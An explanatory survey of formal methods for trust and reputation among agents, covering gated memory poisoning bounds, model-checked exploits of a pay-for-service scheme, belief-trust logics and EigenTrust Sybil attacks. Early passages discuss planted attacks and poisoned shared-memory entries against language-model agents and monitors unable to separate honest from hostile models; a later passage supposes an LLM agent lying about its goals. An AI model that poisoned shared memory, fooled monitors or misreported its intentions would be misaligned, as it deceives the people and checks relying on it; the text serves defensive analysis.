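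In tests with planted attacks, Jiang and colleagues observed no successful attack when a language model controlled the gate. However, even when the gate accepted everything, attacks succeeded at most 10 per cent of the time, compared with up to 80 per cent for some unprotected systems. Because there were few successful attacks to prevent, the experiment is only weak evidence that such a gate would stop a more persistent attacker.

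The shared version shows how quickly assumptions about behaviour come back. An entry becomes available to everyone without further checks once N users have approved it. If an attacker controls f identities, at least N − f honest reviewers must also miss the problem. Suppose each honest reviewer catches a poisoned entry with probability at least q, even after all the earlier reviewers have missed it. The chance that the entry gets through undisputed is then at most

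(1 − q)^(N − f).

With N = 10, f = 4 and q = 0.8, this is 0.2⁶, or about 1 in 16,000. The full bound adds a term for disputed entries, which a larger N does not reduce. If all the reviewers run the same model, though, an entry that fools one will probably fool the rest, and q could be close to zero after the first mistake. Jiang and colleagues recommend a mix of models for this reason, but each agent community in their own trial used a single model family. In that small sample, none of the 12 poisoned entries they submitted became generally available.

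### Why competence and honesty are harder

Proofs that hold for any model output can cover identity, scope and the origin of data, because the surrounding software can check these without relying on the model. It can check a signature against a key and a payment against a limit, and label a document when it arrives. The model cannot change the results if it cannot bypass the software. The RT analysis of delegated credentials works for the same reason, since it also allows the other agents to do anything their credentials permit.

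Competence concerns whether an agent's answer is right, while honesty concerns why the agent gave it. Suppose the freight agent has a genuine card and valid credentials, and the user has approved its quote at the gate. The quote could still be 30 per cent too high, either because the agent misread the weight or because its owner told it to overcharge. The messages would be identical in both cases. David and colleagues write of their own monitor that if a benign model and a hostile one produce the same observable actions, no monitor given only those actions can tell them apart.

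The software can still limit the damage. If the monitor caps payments to the freight company at €500, the company can't receive more than that through the assistant, however dishonest its agent is. This is often more useful than a trust score, because it doesn't depend on predicting anyone's behaviour. But the cap doesn't help the assistant choose between two freight companies that both stay under it. To choose, the assistant needs evidence of how each has behaved before, which registries such as ERC-8004 are meant to collect, and some reason to expect that behaviour to continue.

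## A pay-for-service reputation scheme checked as a game

Agents can plan around a mechanism that records their past behavior. Kwiatkowska, Parker and Simaitis (2013), in *Strategic Analysis of Trust Models for User-Centric Networks*, used a program to search for the best plan against one such scheme. With some settings, the best plan was to pay for a few services and then take an unlimited number for free.

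Bogliolo and colleagues had proposed the scheme a year earlier for networks where users provide services to one another, such as a connection for a nearby device. It combines reputation with a virtual currency, so that users who pay reliably are charged less.

### How the scheme works

The provider delivers a service first, and the requester then decides whether to pay. The provider is therefore the truster and the requester the trustee. Each provider keeps a direct trust score for the requester, a whole number from 0 to 10 that starts at 5. When a request arrives, the provider combines its own score with the average score that the other providers report:

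T = α · direct + (1 − α) · recommended

The provider accepts the request if T is at least 5. The setting α, between 0 and 1, controls how much it relies on its own experience. At α = 0.8, its own score has four times the weight of the recommendations.

The price depends only on the direct score:

price = C_min + (C_max − C_min) / T′ · (T′ − direct), if direct is below T′

price = C_min, otherwise

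Kwiatkowska and colleagues used a minimum price of 2, a maximum of 10 and a T′ of 8. A requester with a direct score of 5 pays 2 + (8/8) · (8 − 5) = 5. With these settings, the price is 10 minus the score, but never less than 2.

After accepting a request, the provider cancels it with probability 0.05, to model failed negotiations. Otherwise it delivers the service. If the requester pays, its score with that provider rises by 1. If it doesn't, the score falls by a fixed penalty or, in the harshest version, drops to 0.

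The model has three providers and one requester. Its code, published with PRISM's *Trust Models for User-Centric Networks*, raises the requester's score before calculating the price, so a requester that starts with a score of 5 pays 4 for its first service instead of 5. The costs below follow the code.

### One player against the rules

PRISM-games is a model checker for stochastic multi-player games. Kwiatkowska and colleagues used the turn-based kind, in which exactly one player chooses an action in each state and chance then determines the next state. The requester chooses which provider to ask and whether to pay, and chance determines whether the provider cancels. The providers just follow the scheme in the basic model, so it is a one-player game against chance. They get choices later, when Kwiatkowska and colleagues look for repairs.

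Questions to the tool are written in rPATL, short for probabilistic alternating-time temporal logic with rewards. The main one is:

`⟨⟨requester⟩⟩ R{unpaid} max=? [ Fᶜ services = k ]`

This query computes the largest expected number of unpaid services that the requester can secure by the time it has had k services, whatever the other players do. The double brackets contain the players trying to achieve the goal. R adds up a reward, here one point for each unpaid service, and F means "eventually". The small c means the tool keeps adding up the reward if the requester never reaches k services.

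Another query finds the lowest cost of buying k services. It uses ∞ in place of c, so failing to reach k counts as infinitely expensive. Otherwise, the cheapest plan would be to buy nothing.

The tool returns the number and can also produce a strategy that achieves it. This is called strategy synthesis, and it shows how an attack works as well as that one exists. The logic cannot express what a player believes because it has no belief operators.

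### Free services without end

For a requester that wants 20 services, the data behind Kwiatkowska and colleagues' graphs give these results:

| Weight on own experience (α) | Penalty for not paying | Most unpaid services out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 points | 14 |
| 0.8 | 1 point | 11 |
| 0.8 | 2 points | 8 |
| 0.8 | score drops to 0 | 3 |

The settings in the top row are the most serious case because the requester pays for a fixed number of services and gets every later one free, so the unpaid share approaches 100 per cent as k grows.

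Suppose the requester has cheated one provider so often that its direct score there is 0, while the other providers report a perfect 10. The cheated provider computes

0.5 · 0 + 0.5 · 10 = 5,

which meets the threshold, so it serves the requester again. The requester doesn't pay, but its score is already 0 and cannot fall further. Nothing has changed, and the requester can repeat this forever. With α = 0.8, the result is 0.8 · 0 + 0.2 · 10 = 2, and the provider refuses.

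In general, the attack is possible if some provider's acceptance threshold is at most (1 − α) times the highest trust level. With a threshold of 5 and a top score of 10, any α above 0.5 prevents it. Raising the threshold to 6 would also work, but it would shut out all newcomers, who start at 5.

Kwiatkowska and colleagues say the attack requires paying for five services, although 14 unpaid services out of 20 would leave six paid. Five payments raise the score with one provider from 5 to 10, which is enough if the victim hears only from that provider. If the victim averages reports from both other providers, the score with each must reach 10, which takes ten payments.

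The cost therefore grows with the number of providers that share their scores, and Kwiatkowska and colleagues consider the attack viable only in a small network. They add that a larger network gives protection only if providers also share their starting scores for requesters they have never met. If they share scores only for requesters they have met, one provider's excellent score counts as much in a large network as in a small one.

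### A pricing flaw and two repairs

Setting α to 0.8 rules out unlimited free service, but the requester can still do better than the scheme's designers probably intended. With a penalty of one point, an obvious plan is to alternate between paying and not paying, but the cost query showed that the requester could sometimes do better. Four services cost no more than two, and eleven cost no more than nine.

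Following the rules by hand shows how one payment can buy four services:

| Provider asked | Trust level T | Does the requester pay? | Scores afterwards (providers 1, 2, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 · 5 + 0.2 · 5 = 5.0 | Yes, 4 units | 6, 5, 5 |
| 2 | 0.8 · 5 + 0.2 · 5.5 = 5.1 | No | 6, 4, 5 |
| 3 | 0.8 · 5 + 0.2 · 5 = 5.0 | No | 6, 4, 4 |
| 1 | 0.8 · 6 + 0.2 · 4 = 5.6 | No | 5, 4, 4 |

Provider 3 would have refused if it had known only that provider 2 was not paid. But provider 1 was paid, and its good report cancels out the bad one, so provider 3 provides the service and loses money.

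To repair this, Kwiatkowska and colleagues let the providers decide after each transaction whether to share their scores. They used the tool to compute the best sharing strategy for providers that cooperate with one another, and found a simple rule in the result: a provider should share its score only when it trusts the requester less than the other providers do. When they built this rule into the model, it worked as well as the computed strategy.

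In the example, provider 1 no longer reports its 6. Provider 2 still gives a free service and reports a 4. Provider 3 computes 0.8 · 5 + 0.2 · 4 = 4.8 and refuses. The requester has to pay a second time to get four services, which raises the cost of those four from 4 to 7. Eleven services now cost 13 instead of 11.

This is a modest improvement. Twenty services cost 23 after the repair, which is the price of ten payments to one provider (4 + 3 + 8 · 2), so the requester can still get about half of its services free. Sharing only bad news also prevents an honest requester from using a good record with one provider to win over another, which is a large part of what a reputation is for.

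The computed strategies also showed that the requester does best by making all its payments to one provider. Prices depend only on the direct score, so paying one provider repeatedly soon brings its price down to 2. In the best plan for 20 services, provider 1 received nine payments and the other two received none. Kwiatkowska and colleagues note that this may or may not be desirable. If the income should be spread, they suggest adding a surcharge equal to the largest difference between the provider's score for the requester and any other provider's. The best plan then gives each provider three payments.

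The surcharge doesn't reduce cheating, though. The three providers had 8, 2 and 1 unpaid services before the change and 4, 4 and 3 after it, a total of 11 both times.

### Why earlier checks had missed this

Aldini and Bogliolo (2012) had already used model checking to examine several performance properties of the scheme's incentives in *Model Checking of Trust-Based User-Centric Cooperative Networks*. Most of this earlier work used Markov chains, in which every choice has a fixed probability.

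Suppose a modeller assumes that the requester pays with probability 0.9. The model checker then correctly computes the provider's average income under that assumption. A real requester that had noticed the flaw would exploit it every time, but the modelled requester refuses to pay 20 times in a row with probability only 0.1²⁰, so the attack has no visible effect on the average.

The earlier work included some Markov decision processes, which leave choices open, to assess the worst case for providers. Kwiatkowska and colleagues say that conventional model checking would have had difficulty finding the problems. This seems slightly too strong for the unlimited free service, because only one player in their basic model has any choices, so the model amounts to a Markov decision process. Finding that problem depended on leaving the requester's choices open, asking what the requester could gain,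 and then examining the winning strategy. A game model became necessary for the sharing repair, where the providers and the requester have opposing aims.

The 2013 model was also limited to one transaction at a time, so each provider could report a missing payment before the requester approached the next. The PRISM project has since published a version in which the requester can contact several providers at once. The requester gets more unpaid services this way because it can cheat several providers before they can warn each other. A bound proved for the 2013 model would therefore be too optimistic for a network where requests overlap, as they usually do between software agents.

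### Other ways to search for attacks

Aldini found the same unlimited free service without using a game, through trust temporal logic (TTL), his logic of trust levels and actions. EG and EF are like AG and AF, except that they require a property to hold on at least one run instead of every run.

He studied one requester and three providers with different temperaments, again with scores from 0 to 10. The risky provider starts with a trust of 2 in the requester, accepts requests at a level of 2 and gives equal weight to its own experience and to recommendations. The cautious provider starts at 5, requires 5, gives its own experience a weight of 0.8 and drops the score to 0 after one unpaid service. One question was whether the risky provider could ever accept a request when its direct trust was too low:

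`EF (direct trust < 2 ∧ accept)`

The answer was yes for the risky provider and no for the cautious one, with its threshold of 5. Aldini then checked a formula of the form `EF(EG free)`, where `free` stands for the steps of an unpaid transaction. It was true for the risky provider, so the requester can reach a point from which it can take unpaid services forever. Kwiatkowska and colleagues' condition predicts this, because the threshold of 2 is well below 0.5 · 10.

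False reports can also cause the opposite problem. If the other two providers falsely report a trust of 0, the risky provider computes 0.5 · 2 + 0.5 · 0 = 1 and turns everyone away. Aldini found that a starting trust of at least 4 prevents this, which agrees with the arithmetic, since 0.5 · 4 + 0.5 · 0 = 2.

Basic TTL gives yes-or-no answers, so it can show that cheating is possible but not how much the cheater gains. Aldini also describes a version with probabilities. A later paper, *A Formal Framework for Modeling Trust and Reputation in Collective Adaptive Systems* (Aldini, 2016), adds an action for rating an interaction that never took place, and groups that agents can join and leave. These additions make it possible to model fabricated praise, slander, and agents that abandon a ruined reputation and return under another name.

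*Modelling and Quantitative Verification of Reputation Systems Against Malicious Attackers* (Bidgoly and Tork Ladani, 2015) presents a more general tool for comparing scoring rules. It models the system as a Markov decision process with three parts: the formula that computes the reputation, the behaviour of the honest agents, and an attacker that maximises its reward. The method can test a known attack or search for the worst possible one without anyone specifying it beforehand. The paper applies it to the beta score and to eBay's reputation model. Such a search is designed to find plans like that of the seller described earlier, who is honest only until its score is high enough to cheat.

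A follow-up, *Modeling and quantitative verification of trust systems against malicious attackers* (Bidgoly and Torkladani, 2016), considers attackers that also give dishonest recommendations. *Model checking of robustness properties in trust and reputation systems* (Ghasempouri and Torkladani, 2020) presents a dedicated tool, TRIM-Checker. Its users can write their own robustness requirements in a logic with probabilities, actions and rewards, instead of relying on one built-in measure of damage. The paper uses the tool to compare eBay's model, the beta score and a third model called CORE.

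A comparison like this is more informative than testing each score against the same few attacks, because each score faces the attack that works best against it. The comparison still depends on the reward the modeller gives the attacker. A search for the most profitable fraud may miss a competitor willing to lose money to ruin somebody's reputation.

### From four agents to four thousand

All these tools have trouble with large models. In the pay-for-service model, three providers each hold one of 11 possible scores, which gives 11³ = 1,331 combinations. The model also counts paid and unpaid services, and for up to 20 services there are 231 possible pairs of counts. Together these give up to about 307,000 combinations, before counting the steps within a transaction. Many are unreachable, and a computer can easily handle the rest.

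Each additional provider multiplies the number of score combinations by 11. Ten providers have about 26 billion combinations, and for four thousand providers the number of combinations has 4,166 digits. Finer scores also increase the number. With a scale from 0 to 100, three providers already have about a million combinations. If all the agents score one another, the number of scores grows roughly with the square of the number of agents. Four agents then have 12 scores, which give about three trillion combinations with 11 possible values per score.

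Another problem is that the beta score's counts of good and bad outcomes can grow without limit. PRISM-games requires every variable to have finitely many values, so a modeller would have to cap the counts or use a coarser scale.

Symmetry helps somewhat. If all the providers follow the same rules, only the number of providers with each score matters. This reduces the 1,331 combinations to 286, but with four thousand providers, about 3 × 10²⁹ remain.

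Verification also takes more computation when several players pursue their own aims. *Automatic Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Systems* (2020) describes how version 3.0 of PRISM-games added support for simultaneous moves and equilibria, in which no player can do better by changing only its own strategy. To find an equilibrium, the tool has to solve many small two-player games. The paper reports that solving a game from one test family took 0.3 seconds when each player had 8 actions and almost 13 minutes when each had 16.

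A result for four agents can be useful for a larger network only if it comes with an argument about what the extra agents change. Kwiatkowska and colleagues justify using only one requester by arguing that a provider's decision about one requester doesn't depend on its trust in any other. Their three-provider model also revealed the unlimited attack, but the number of payments it takes in a larger network depends on the rule for sharing scores. With four thousand providers that all share their scores, the attack requires the other 3,999 to give top marks, which would take 19,995 payments. If only providers that have met the requester report, five payments could be enough.

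Finding no attack in a small model is weaker evidence. Aldini found that the risky provider still accepts requests if one provider gives the requester a recommendation of 10 and up to four others lie and report 0. With four liars, the average recommendation is 10/5 = 2, and the trust level is 0.5 · 2 + 0.5 · 2 = 2, which just meets the threshold. With five, the average falls to 10/6 and the trust level to about 1.83, so the provider refuses. Checking only the cases with one to four liars would miss this failure.

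A general proof avoids this problem. Under the harshest penalty, with α = 0.8, a provider's direct score for a requester is 0 after one unpaid service. Its trust level is then at most 0.2 · 10 = 2, so it refuses every later request from that requester. The score can change only after a service, so it stays at 0. No provider can therefore lose more than one service to the same requester, whether there are three providers or four thousand, which explains the 3 in the table of results. The provider also permanently refuses an honest requester whose payment went astray once.

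Theorems can also reduce the number of attackers a tool has to consider. Muller and colleagues prove that, in their model of attackers, any trust system robust against one attacker is robust against several. Aldini's fifth liar shows that this isn't true for every model, so it must depend on how much the single attacker is allowed to do. Muller and colleagues also prove that their attacker can follow every possible strategy.

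Even the proof about the harshest penalty assumes that the requester keeps its name. A requester that could return as a newcomer would start again at 5, take one service from each provider that accepted it, and leave without paying. The 2013 model does not cover this case because its only requester cannot leave and come back. *A Survey on Quantitative Modeling of Trust in Online Social Networks* points out that many platforms let users create several identities, which weakens any penalty for a breach of trust.

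## An investment game in a logic of belief and trust

Huang and colleagues designed a logic called PRTL* (probabilistic rational temporal logic) that can express what a truster believes about the trustee's aims and likely behavior, which the game logic used on the pay-for-service scheme cannot. They explain it with a game in which one player hands money to another.

### The game

Alice has 10 dollars and Bob has 5. Alice can withhold her money or invest it with Bob, who then turns the combined 15 dollars into 40. Bob either shares the 40 dollars equally or keeps it all. The table gives Alice's final amount first.

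| | Bob shares | Bob keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Alice invests | 20, 20 | 0, 40 |
| Alice withholds | 10, 5 | 10, 5 |

If both players care only about money, Bob will keep the 40 dollars. Alice foresees this and withholds her money, so both end up with less than they could have had. Huang and colleagues note that experiments have not confirmed this prediction. One explanation is that Bob also values Alice's trust. If gaining it is worth 5 dollars to him and losing it is as bad as losing 20, then sharing the money is worth 25 dollars to him and keeping it all is worth only 20, so Alice can safely invest.

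In PRTL*, the players' motives are part of the model. Alice is either active and invests with probability 0.9, or passive and invests with probability 0.3. Bob is either an opportunist, who always keeps the money, or an investor, who hopes to do business with Alice again. An investor shares only if he believes with probability above 0.7 that Alice is active. In the logic, "investor" and "opportunist" are goals, while sharing and keeping are intentions, which directly determine what Bob does.

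Neither player can see the other's goal, so the modeller gives each player prior beliefs about it. Bob initially believes that Alice is active with probability 2/3 and passive with probability 1/3. Alice initially believes that Bob is an investor with probability 1/2.

To find Bob's belief at any moment, one lists the histories that fit everything he has observed and divides the probability of each by their total. Before Alice acts, there is one history in which she is active and one in which she is passive. Their probabilities are 2/3 and 1/3, which already add up to 1, so his belief equals his prior. Once Alice invests, the two histories have these probabilities:

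active: 2/3 · 0.9 = 0.6

passive: 1/3 · 0.3 = 0.1

Bob now believes that Alice is active with probability 0.6/0.7 = 6/7, or about 0.86. This is above 0.7, so if he is an investor, he shares. His original probability of 2/3 would not have been enough.

The two players can disagree about how likely an outcome is even when both calculate correctly. If Bob is an investor, he believes there is a 0.7 probability that both of them will end up with 20 dollars. An active Alice puts this probability at 27/80, or about 0.34, partly because she doesn't know Bob's goal and partly because she thinks even an investor shares only three times in four.

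### Competence and disposition

PRTL* has separate operators for trust in Bob's competence and trust in his disposition. The competence operator covers his legal intentions, which are those the rules leave open to him, while the disposition operator covers his possible intentions, which are those he might actually adopt after what has happened so far.

For a claim that trust reaches at least a certain level, the two values are:

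competence trust = Σ b(h) · max Pr(ψ | h, x), over Bob's legal intentions x

disposition trust = Σ b(h) · min Pr(ψ | h, x), over Bob's possible intentions x

Here, h is a history that Alice considers possible, b(h) is how strongly she believes in it, and ψ is the outcome she wants. Both kinds of trust are averages over Alice's beliefs. Competence trust is calculated as if Bob chooses the best intention open to him, and disposition trust as if he chooses the worst one he might adopt. For a claim that trust is at most a certain level, the maximum and minimum are swapped.

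Suppose that Alice is active, has just invested, and wants to know whether Bob will share:

| Bob's goal | Alice's belief | Best legal case | Worst possible case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investor | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| Opportunist | 1/2 | 1 | 0 |
| Weighted average | | 1 | 1/2 |

Alice can be certain that Bob is able to share, but her trust in his willingness is only 1/2.

Her ordinary belief that he will share is lower still, at 1/2 · 3/4 = 3/8, even though disposition trust is supposed to be the worst case. This happens because disposition trust uses Bob's real decision rule, by which an investor is certain to share after Alice invests, while her belief uses her own estimate of 3/4. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that a truster wouldn't normally know the trustee's rule. They describe an alternative definition based on the truster's estimates, which would give 3/8 here, but chose the simpler version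 to avoid estimates about other agents' estimates.

Disposition trust also ignores how likely each possible intention is. If an investor adopted "share" 99 times in 100 and "keep" once, the worst case for an investor would be 0, and Alice's disposition trust would fall from 1/2 to 0. Huang and colleagues therefore advise modellers to allow only one or a few possible intentions at each point.

The operators can appear inside longer formulas. Here are two from the paper, in slightly simplified notation:

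`B[Bob] ≥ 0.6 (next: Alice invests)`

`B[Bob] ≥ 0.7 (DT[Alice, Bob] ≥ 0.5 (eventually: Bob shares))`

The first formula means that Bob believes, with probability at least 0.6, that Alice will invest in the next step. Once both players have their goals, this probability is 2/3 · 0.9 + 1/3 · 0.3 = 0.7, so the formula is true.

In the second, Bob believes, with probability at least 0.7, that Alice's disposition trust in his sharing is at least 0.5. Bob might use a condition like this to decide whether her trust is worth keeping. It is true after she invests, because her trust is exactly 0.5 whether she is active or passive.

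### Why no algorithm can check the full logic

Bob's beliefs depend on everything he has seen, and in a repeated game there is no limit to how much that is. Suppose that Alice's goal never changes. Bob's initial odds that she is active are 2 to 1. Every investment multiplies them by 3, because an active Alice is three times as likely to invest, and every refusal divides them by 7. After m investments and n refusals, the odds are

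2 · 3ᵐ / 7ⁿ to 1.

No two combinations of m and n give the same odds, so Bob can have infinitely many beliefs even though there are only two kinds of Alice. A model checker that enumerated every belief would never finish.

Simple arithmetic can answer many questions in this example. To show that no method works in every case, Huang and colleagues use probabilistic automata, machines that read a word one letter at a time and move at random between finitely many states, with probabilities that depend on the letter. Earlier work showed that no algorithm can decide, for every such machine, whether some word gives it at least a chosen probability of ending in an accepting state.

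The proof turns the machine into a system with a single agent, which sees the letters but not the machine's state. After any word, the agent's belief that the state is accepting equals the probability that the machine accepts the word. Whether the agent could ever hold this belief with at least the chosen probability is therefore the same undecidable question. The construction doesn't use the trust operators, so belief alone makes the logic undecidable. A similar proof shows that no algorithm can always work out intentions that depend on beliefs, as Bob's do.

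Huang and colleagues found three restricted versions that an algorithm can check:

| Version | What it gives up | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| BPRTL* | Unlimited "always" and "until", and unlimited nesting of beliefs and trust | PSPACE-hard, and within exponential time |
| PRTL*₁ | Intentions that depend on beliefs, beliefs about beliefs, the beliefs of more than one agent, and the probability of reaching a belief | PSPACE-complete |
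| PQRTL*₁ | Degrees of belief and trust, and all but one pattern of formula | Polynomial time |

BPRTL* formulas cover only a fixed number of future steps, so the algorithm can store every observation made during those steps. It can check Bob's rule about sharing, but not a claim such as "Alice's trust never falls below one half".

PRTL*₁ allows claims about the unlimited future but has another restriction, which the table omits. A statement about an agent's belief or trust must have the same truth value whenever the agent considers the same set of states possible. Suppose the repeated game returns to the same states in every round. Bob always considers both kinds of Alice possible, but his belief that she is active can rise from 2/3 to 6/7. The statement "Bob believes with probability above 0.7 that Alice is active" then changes from false to true, so PRTL*₁ excludes it. The restriction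 rules out most gradual learning about a partner, which is a large part of trust dynamics.

PQRTL*₁ can express only claims that, with a given probability, an agent will eventually become certain of a permanent fact once it is true. One could ask, for example, whether Alice will find out for sure that Bob has left the network for good.

Huang and colleagues consider the bounded version, BPRTL*, the most practical one to implement. They also suggest giving agents a limited memory, which would make the problem decidable if the agents discarded old observations completely. The forgetting factor in the beta score would not be enough, because it reduces the weight of old evidence but never removes it. If Bob remembered only Alice's last ten choices, by contrast, he could have at most 2¹⁰ = 1,024 different memories.

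### Trust without beliefs

GTL, the logic presented in *Quantitative Group Trust* (Bentahar, Drawel and Sadiki, 2022), avoids the problem by leaving beliefs out. Trust is instead a basic relation between states of the model. In every state, each agent has a recorded value for each of the others. A patient's trust in a physician about some claim depends on the other states that the system can still reach and in which the patient's value for the physician is the same as now. The degree of trust is the share of those states in which the claim is true. If the claim is true in six of eight such states, the patient's trust is 75 per cent.

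GTL also covers groups. "Everyone" trust pools the states that count for any member, while "distributed" trust uses only the states that count for all members. "Propagated" trust follows a chain, as when a patient trusts a radiologist whom her physician recommended. In an earlier logic called BT, a group whose members had no states in common had distributed trust in everything, including contradictions. GTL prevents this by requiring at least one common state.

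A program checks a GTL formula in two stages. It first arranges the relevant states along a labelled path that ends in a marker state, so that the degree of trust becomes the share of states on the path where the claim is true. It then uses an existing model checker for a simpler logic to find the path, and counts the states where the claim is true. Bentahar and colleagues prove that the problem is PSPACE-complete for systems made up of concurrent programs, the same complexity as for ordinary temporal logic without trust operators.

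The drawback is that the degrees of trust are difficult to interpret, since a very unlikely state counts as much as a common one. If the modeller of the patient's case records which of two causes led to each failure, the two bad states become four, and the patient's trust drops from 6/8 to 6/10, although nothing about the physician has changed.

The "everyone" operator can also mislead. Suppose one physician has eight relevant states, all good, and a second has two different ones, both bad. Pooling the ten states gives a trust level of 80 per cent, even though the second physician's own trust is zero.

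### Adding one condition at a time

Salehi Fathabadi and Yazdanpanah model trust in three steps, using a technique called refinement. In their first model, a customer may trust a delivery vehicle with a task if the vehicle is able to do it. The second model adds that the customer must know what the vehicle can do, and the third adds that the vehicle must have committed to this delivery. A nearby vehicle with a full battery would meet the first condition but fail the third if it were already committed to another customer.

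Public commitments replace intentions here. Salehi Fathabadi and Yazdanpanah argue that assuming full access to an agent's intentions would conflict with privacy and with the separation between software components. A truster can look up a commitment, although an agent can break it.

Besides banning self-trust, the model must ensure that every truster always has somebody it can trust with each task. The event that records trust only adds entries, so it cannot make this property false. The property must therefore already be true in the initial state.

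The printed model also appears to contain a circular condition. It defines commitments only for entries already in the trust relation, yet the event requires a commitment before it adds an entry. As printed, the event can never add a new entry. The paper prints only part of the model for lack of space, so the full version may define commitments more broadly. Proving invariants would not reveal such a mistake, because an event that does nothing preserves every invariant. Using a model checker to test whether a customer can ever come to trust a new vehicle would reveal it.

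### Where the numbers come from

All three methods require the modeller to supply facts about the agents. Event-B needs a list of abilities and commitments, and GTL needs each agent's recorded values. PRTL* needs the most: the trustee's goals and intentions, the rule that connects them, and the prior probabilities.

In the trust game, Alice's disposition trust in Bob depends on these inputs. It is 1/2 because the modeller gave him a 1/2 chance of being an investor, and it would have been 0.9 if the modeller had entered 0.9.

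Her trust also depends on Bob's opinion of her. If his prior probability that she is active is p, his belief after she invests is

0.9p / (0.9p + 0.3(1 − p)),

which is above 0.7 only if p is above 7/16. With p = 0.4, his belief reaches only 2/3, so even an investor keeps the money and Alice's disposition trust is 0. She has no way of observing p.

Huang and colleagues suggest basing the priors on past experience, personal preferences or social norms, and treating all options as equally likely if nothing is known. Goals and intentions are easier to specify for a robot whose program stores them explicitly, since the modeller can read them in the code. A trained network has no such list, and nobody has a reliable way to turn its weights into a complete set of goals and a rule for when it will adopt each intention. If Bob is a language-model agent, Alice could ask him his goals, but he might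 describe himself as an investor and keep the money anyway.

She could also have him play 100 trial games and count how often he shares. If he shares in 80, she has a reasonable estimate of how he behaves in trials. But the beta score uses the same kind of evidence, and both require assuming that he will keep behaving this way. The count also doesn't show whether he shared because he thought Alice was active, or whether he would stop if he began to doubt her.

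Without any of this information, Alice has to treat every legal intention as possible, so her competence trust is 1 and her disposition trust is 0, whatever her priors. Both values are correct for any network that might be playing Bob, but she learns from them only that he could share the money and that he could keep it.

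## Reputation in open networks, from EigenTrust to ERC-8004

If Alice knows nothing about Bob, she can ask other agents about him, but then she has to decide whose answers to believe. Reputation systems for open networks, where anyone can join under any name, are designed to assess both Bob and the agents reporting on him in one calculation.

### EigenTrust

*The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks* (Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, 2003) proposed a way to calculate reputation in file-sharing networks, where malicious users answered almost any request with a fake file.

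In EigenTrust, each agent rates the agents it has downloaded from. It subtracts the bad downloads from the good ones, replaces negative results with zero, and divides by the total so that its ratings add up to 1. If Dana has had three good downloads from Eli and one from Finn, she rates Eli 0.75 and Finn 0.25. Because of the division, an agent can't gain influence by giving its friends enormous ratings. But the ratings no longer distinguish an agent that has cheated Dana from one she has never met, since both get zero.

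An agent's score should depend on its ratings, and ratings from agents with high scores should count for more. This is circular, so EigenTrust starts with a guess and improves it repeatedly:

t ← (1 − a) · Cᵀt + a · p

Here, t is the list of scores and C is the table of ratings, with one row per rater. Multiplying by Cᵀ (C with its rows and columns swapped) passes each agent's score on to the others in proportion to the ratings it gave them. The starting weights p add up to 1 and go to a few agents that the designers trust in advance, such as the network's first members. If an agent has rated no one positively, p serves as its row of C. With a = 0.2, a new score is 80 per cent what other agents pass on and 20 per cent starting weight.

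Suppose Dana has all the starting weight, and Eli and Finn both rate her 1. Starting from t = p, Dana's score goes from 1 to 0.2, then to 0.84 and 0.33, and eventually settles at 5/9. Eli gets 0.8 · 0.75 · 5/9 = 1/3, and Finn gets 0.8 · 0.25 · 5/9 = 1/9.

### Why the scores settle, whatever the ratings

Take any two lists of scores, t and u, and measure the distance between them by adding up the absolute differences. One step turns them into t′ and u′. The term a · p is the same for both, so it cancels:

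‖t′ − u′‖ = (1 − a) · ‖Cᵀ(t − u)‖ ≤ (1 − a) · ‖t − u‖

The inequality holds because each agent's ratings add up to 1, so multiplying by Cᵀ only redistributes the differences. Positive and negative differences may cancel, but their total size can't grow.

Each step thus multiplies the distance between two lists of scores by at most 1 − a. Successive changes to the scores shrink at least as fast, so the scores converge. The limit doesn't depend on the starting guess, because a step leaves any limit unchanged but would bring two different limits closer together. Two lists of scores are never more than 2 apart, so after k steps the error is at most 2 · (1 − a)ᵏ. With a = 0.2, that is under 0.00003 after 50 steps. In a simulation of 1,000 agents by Kamvar and colleagues, the scores had practically stopped changing after fewer than ten steps.

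The EigenTrust paper justifies convergence differently, arguing that the starting weights make every agent reachable from every other by following ratings. This isn't quite true if an agent has no starting weight and no ratings from others, but the argument above covers that case too.

The proof assumes only that each agent's ratings are non-negative and add up to 1, which the division guarantees, so it holds even if every rating is false. It shows that the calculation has a definite answer, but not whether agents with high scores provide good files. It also treats the ratings as fixed. If Finn starts cheating tomorrow, the ratings change and the calculation converges to a different answer, but the theorem doesn't cover how Finn will behave or how soon the others will notice.

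A running network also has to ensure that agents perform the calculation honestly. EigenTrust has several other agents compute each agent's score separately, rather than letting the agent compute its own, and uses the majority result. A formula chooses these agents based on the identifier of the agent being scored. This protection fails if one party controls most of them.

### Adding false identities

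Suppose Finn creates a second account, and each of his two accounts gives its whole rating to the other. Nobody else has dealt with the new account, and Finn hasn't provided any more files.

| Agent | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| Dana | 0.56 | 0.38 |
| Eli | 0.33 | 0.23 |
| Finn | 0.11 | 0.21 |
| Finn's second account | – | 0.17 |

Finn's score nearly doubles, and his two accounts' combined score now equals Dana's. Without the second account, he couldn't have raised his score by lying. His best option was to rate Dana, because she is the one who passes some of the score he gives her back to him.

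The starting weights do limit the damage. Let f be the total that honest agents pass to Finn's accounts, before the factor 1 − a. If his accounts rate only one another, their total score T satisfies T = (1 − a)(f + T), so

T = f · (1 − a) / a.

With a = 0.2, this limit is 4f, and Finn can't raise it by adding false accounts if f stays the same. If honest agents pass nothing to Finn, all his accounts stay at zero. Raising a to 0.5 would lower the limit from 4f to f. But the agents trusted in advance would then always hold at least half of the total score, and everyone else's experience would count for less.

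All this depends on Finn having no starting weight. If every account started with equal weight, and Finn added 97 false accounts to the original three, he would own 98 of the 100 accounts and at least 98 per cent of the total score. Kamvar and colleagues therefore stress that none of the agents trusted in advance may belong to a malicious group. They suggest choosing very few such agents, but leave open how best to choose them.

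### Why a score that treats everyone alike fails

A reputation function is symmetric if each agent's score depends only on the pattern of ratings, not on the agents' names. EigenTrust is symmetric when every account gets equal starting weight, but not when all the starting weight goes to the founders. Cheng and Friedman (2005) proved in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms* that no symmetric function resists false identities.

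A copying argument shows why. Suppose that Eli has a higher score than Finn. Finn creates a false copy of every agent in the network and has the copies rate one another exactly as the originals do. Swapping each agent with its copy leaves the pattern of ratings unchanged, so a symmetric function must give Eli and his copy the same score. Finn, who used to score below Eli, now controls an account that scores the same as Eli's, although no honest agent has rated any of the new accounts. A symmetric function can prevent this only by giving all agents the same score, which makes the score useless.

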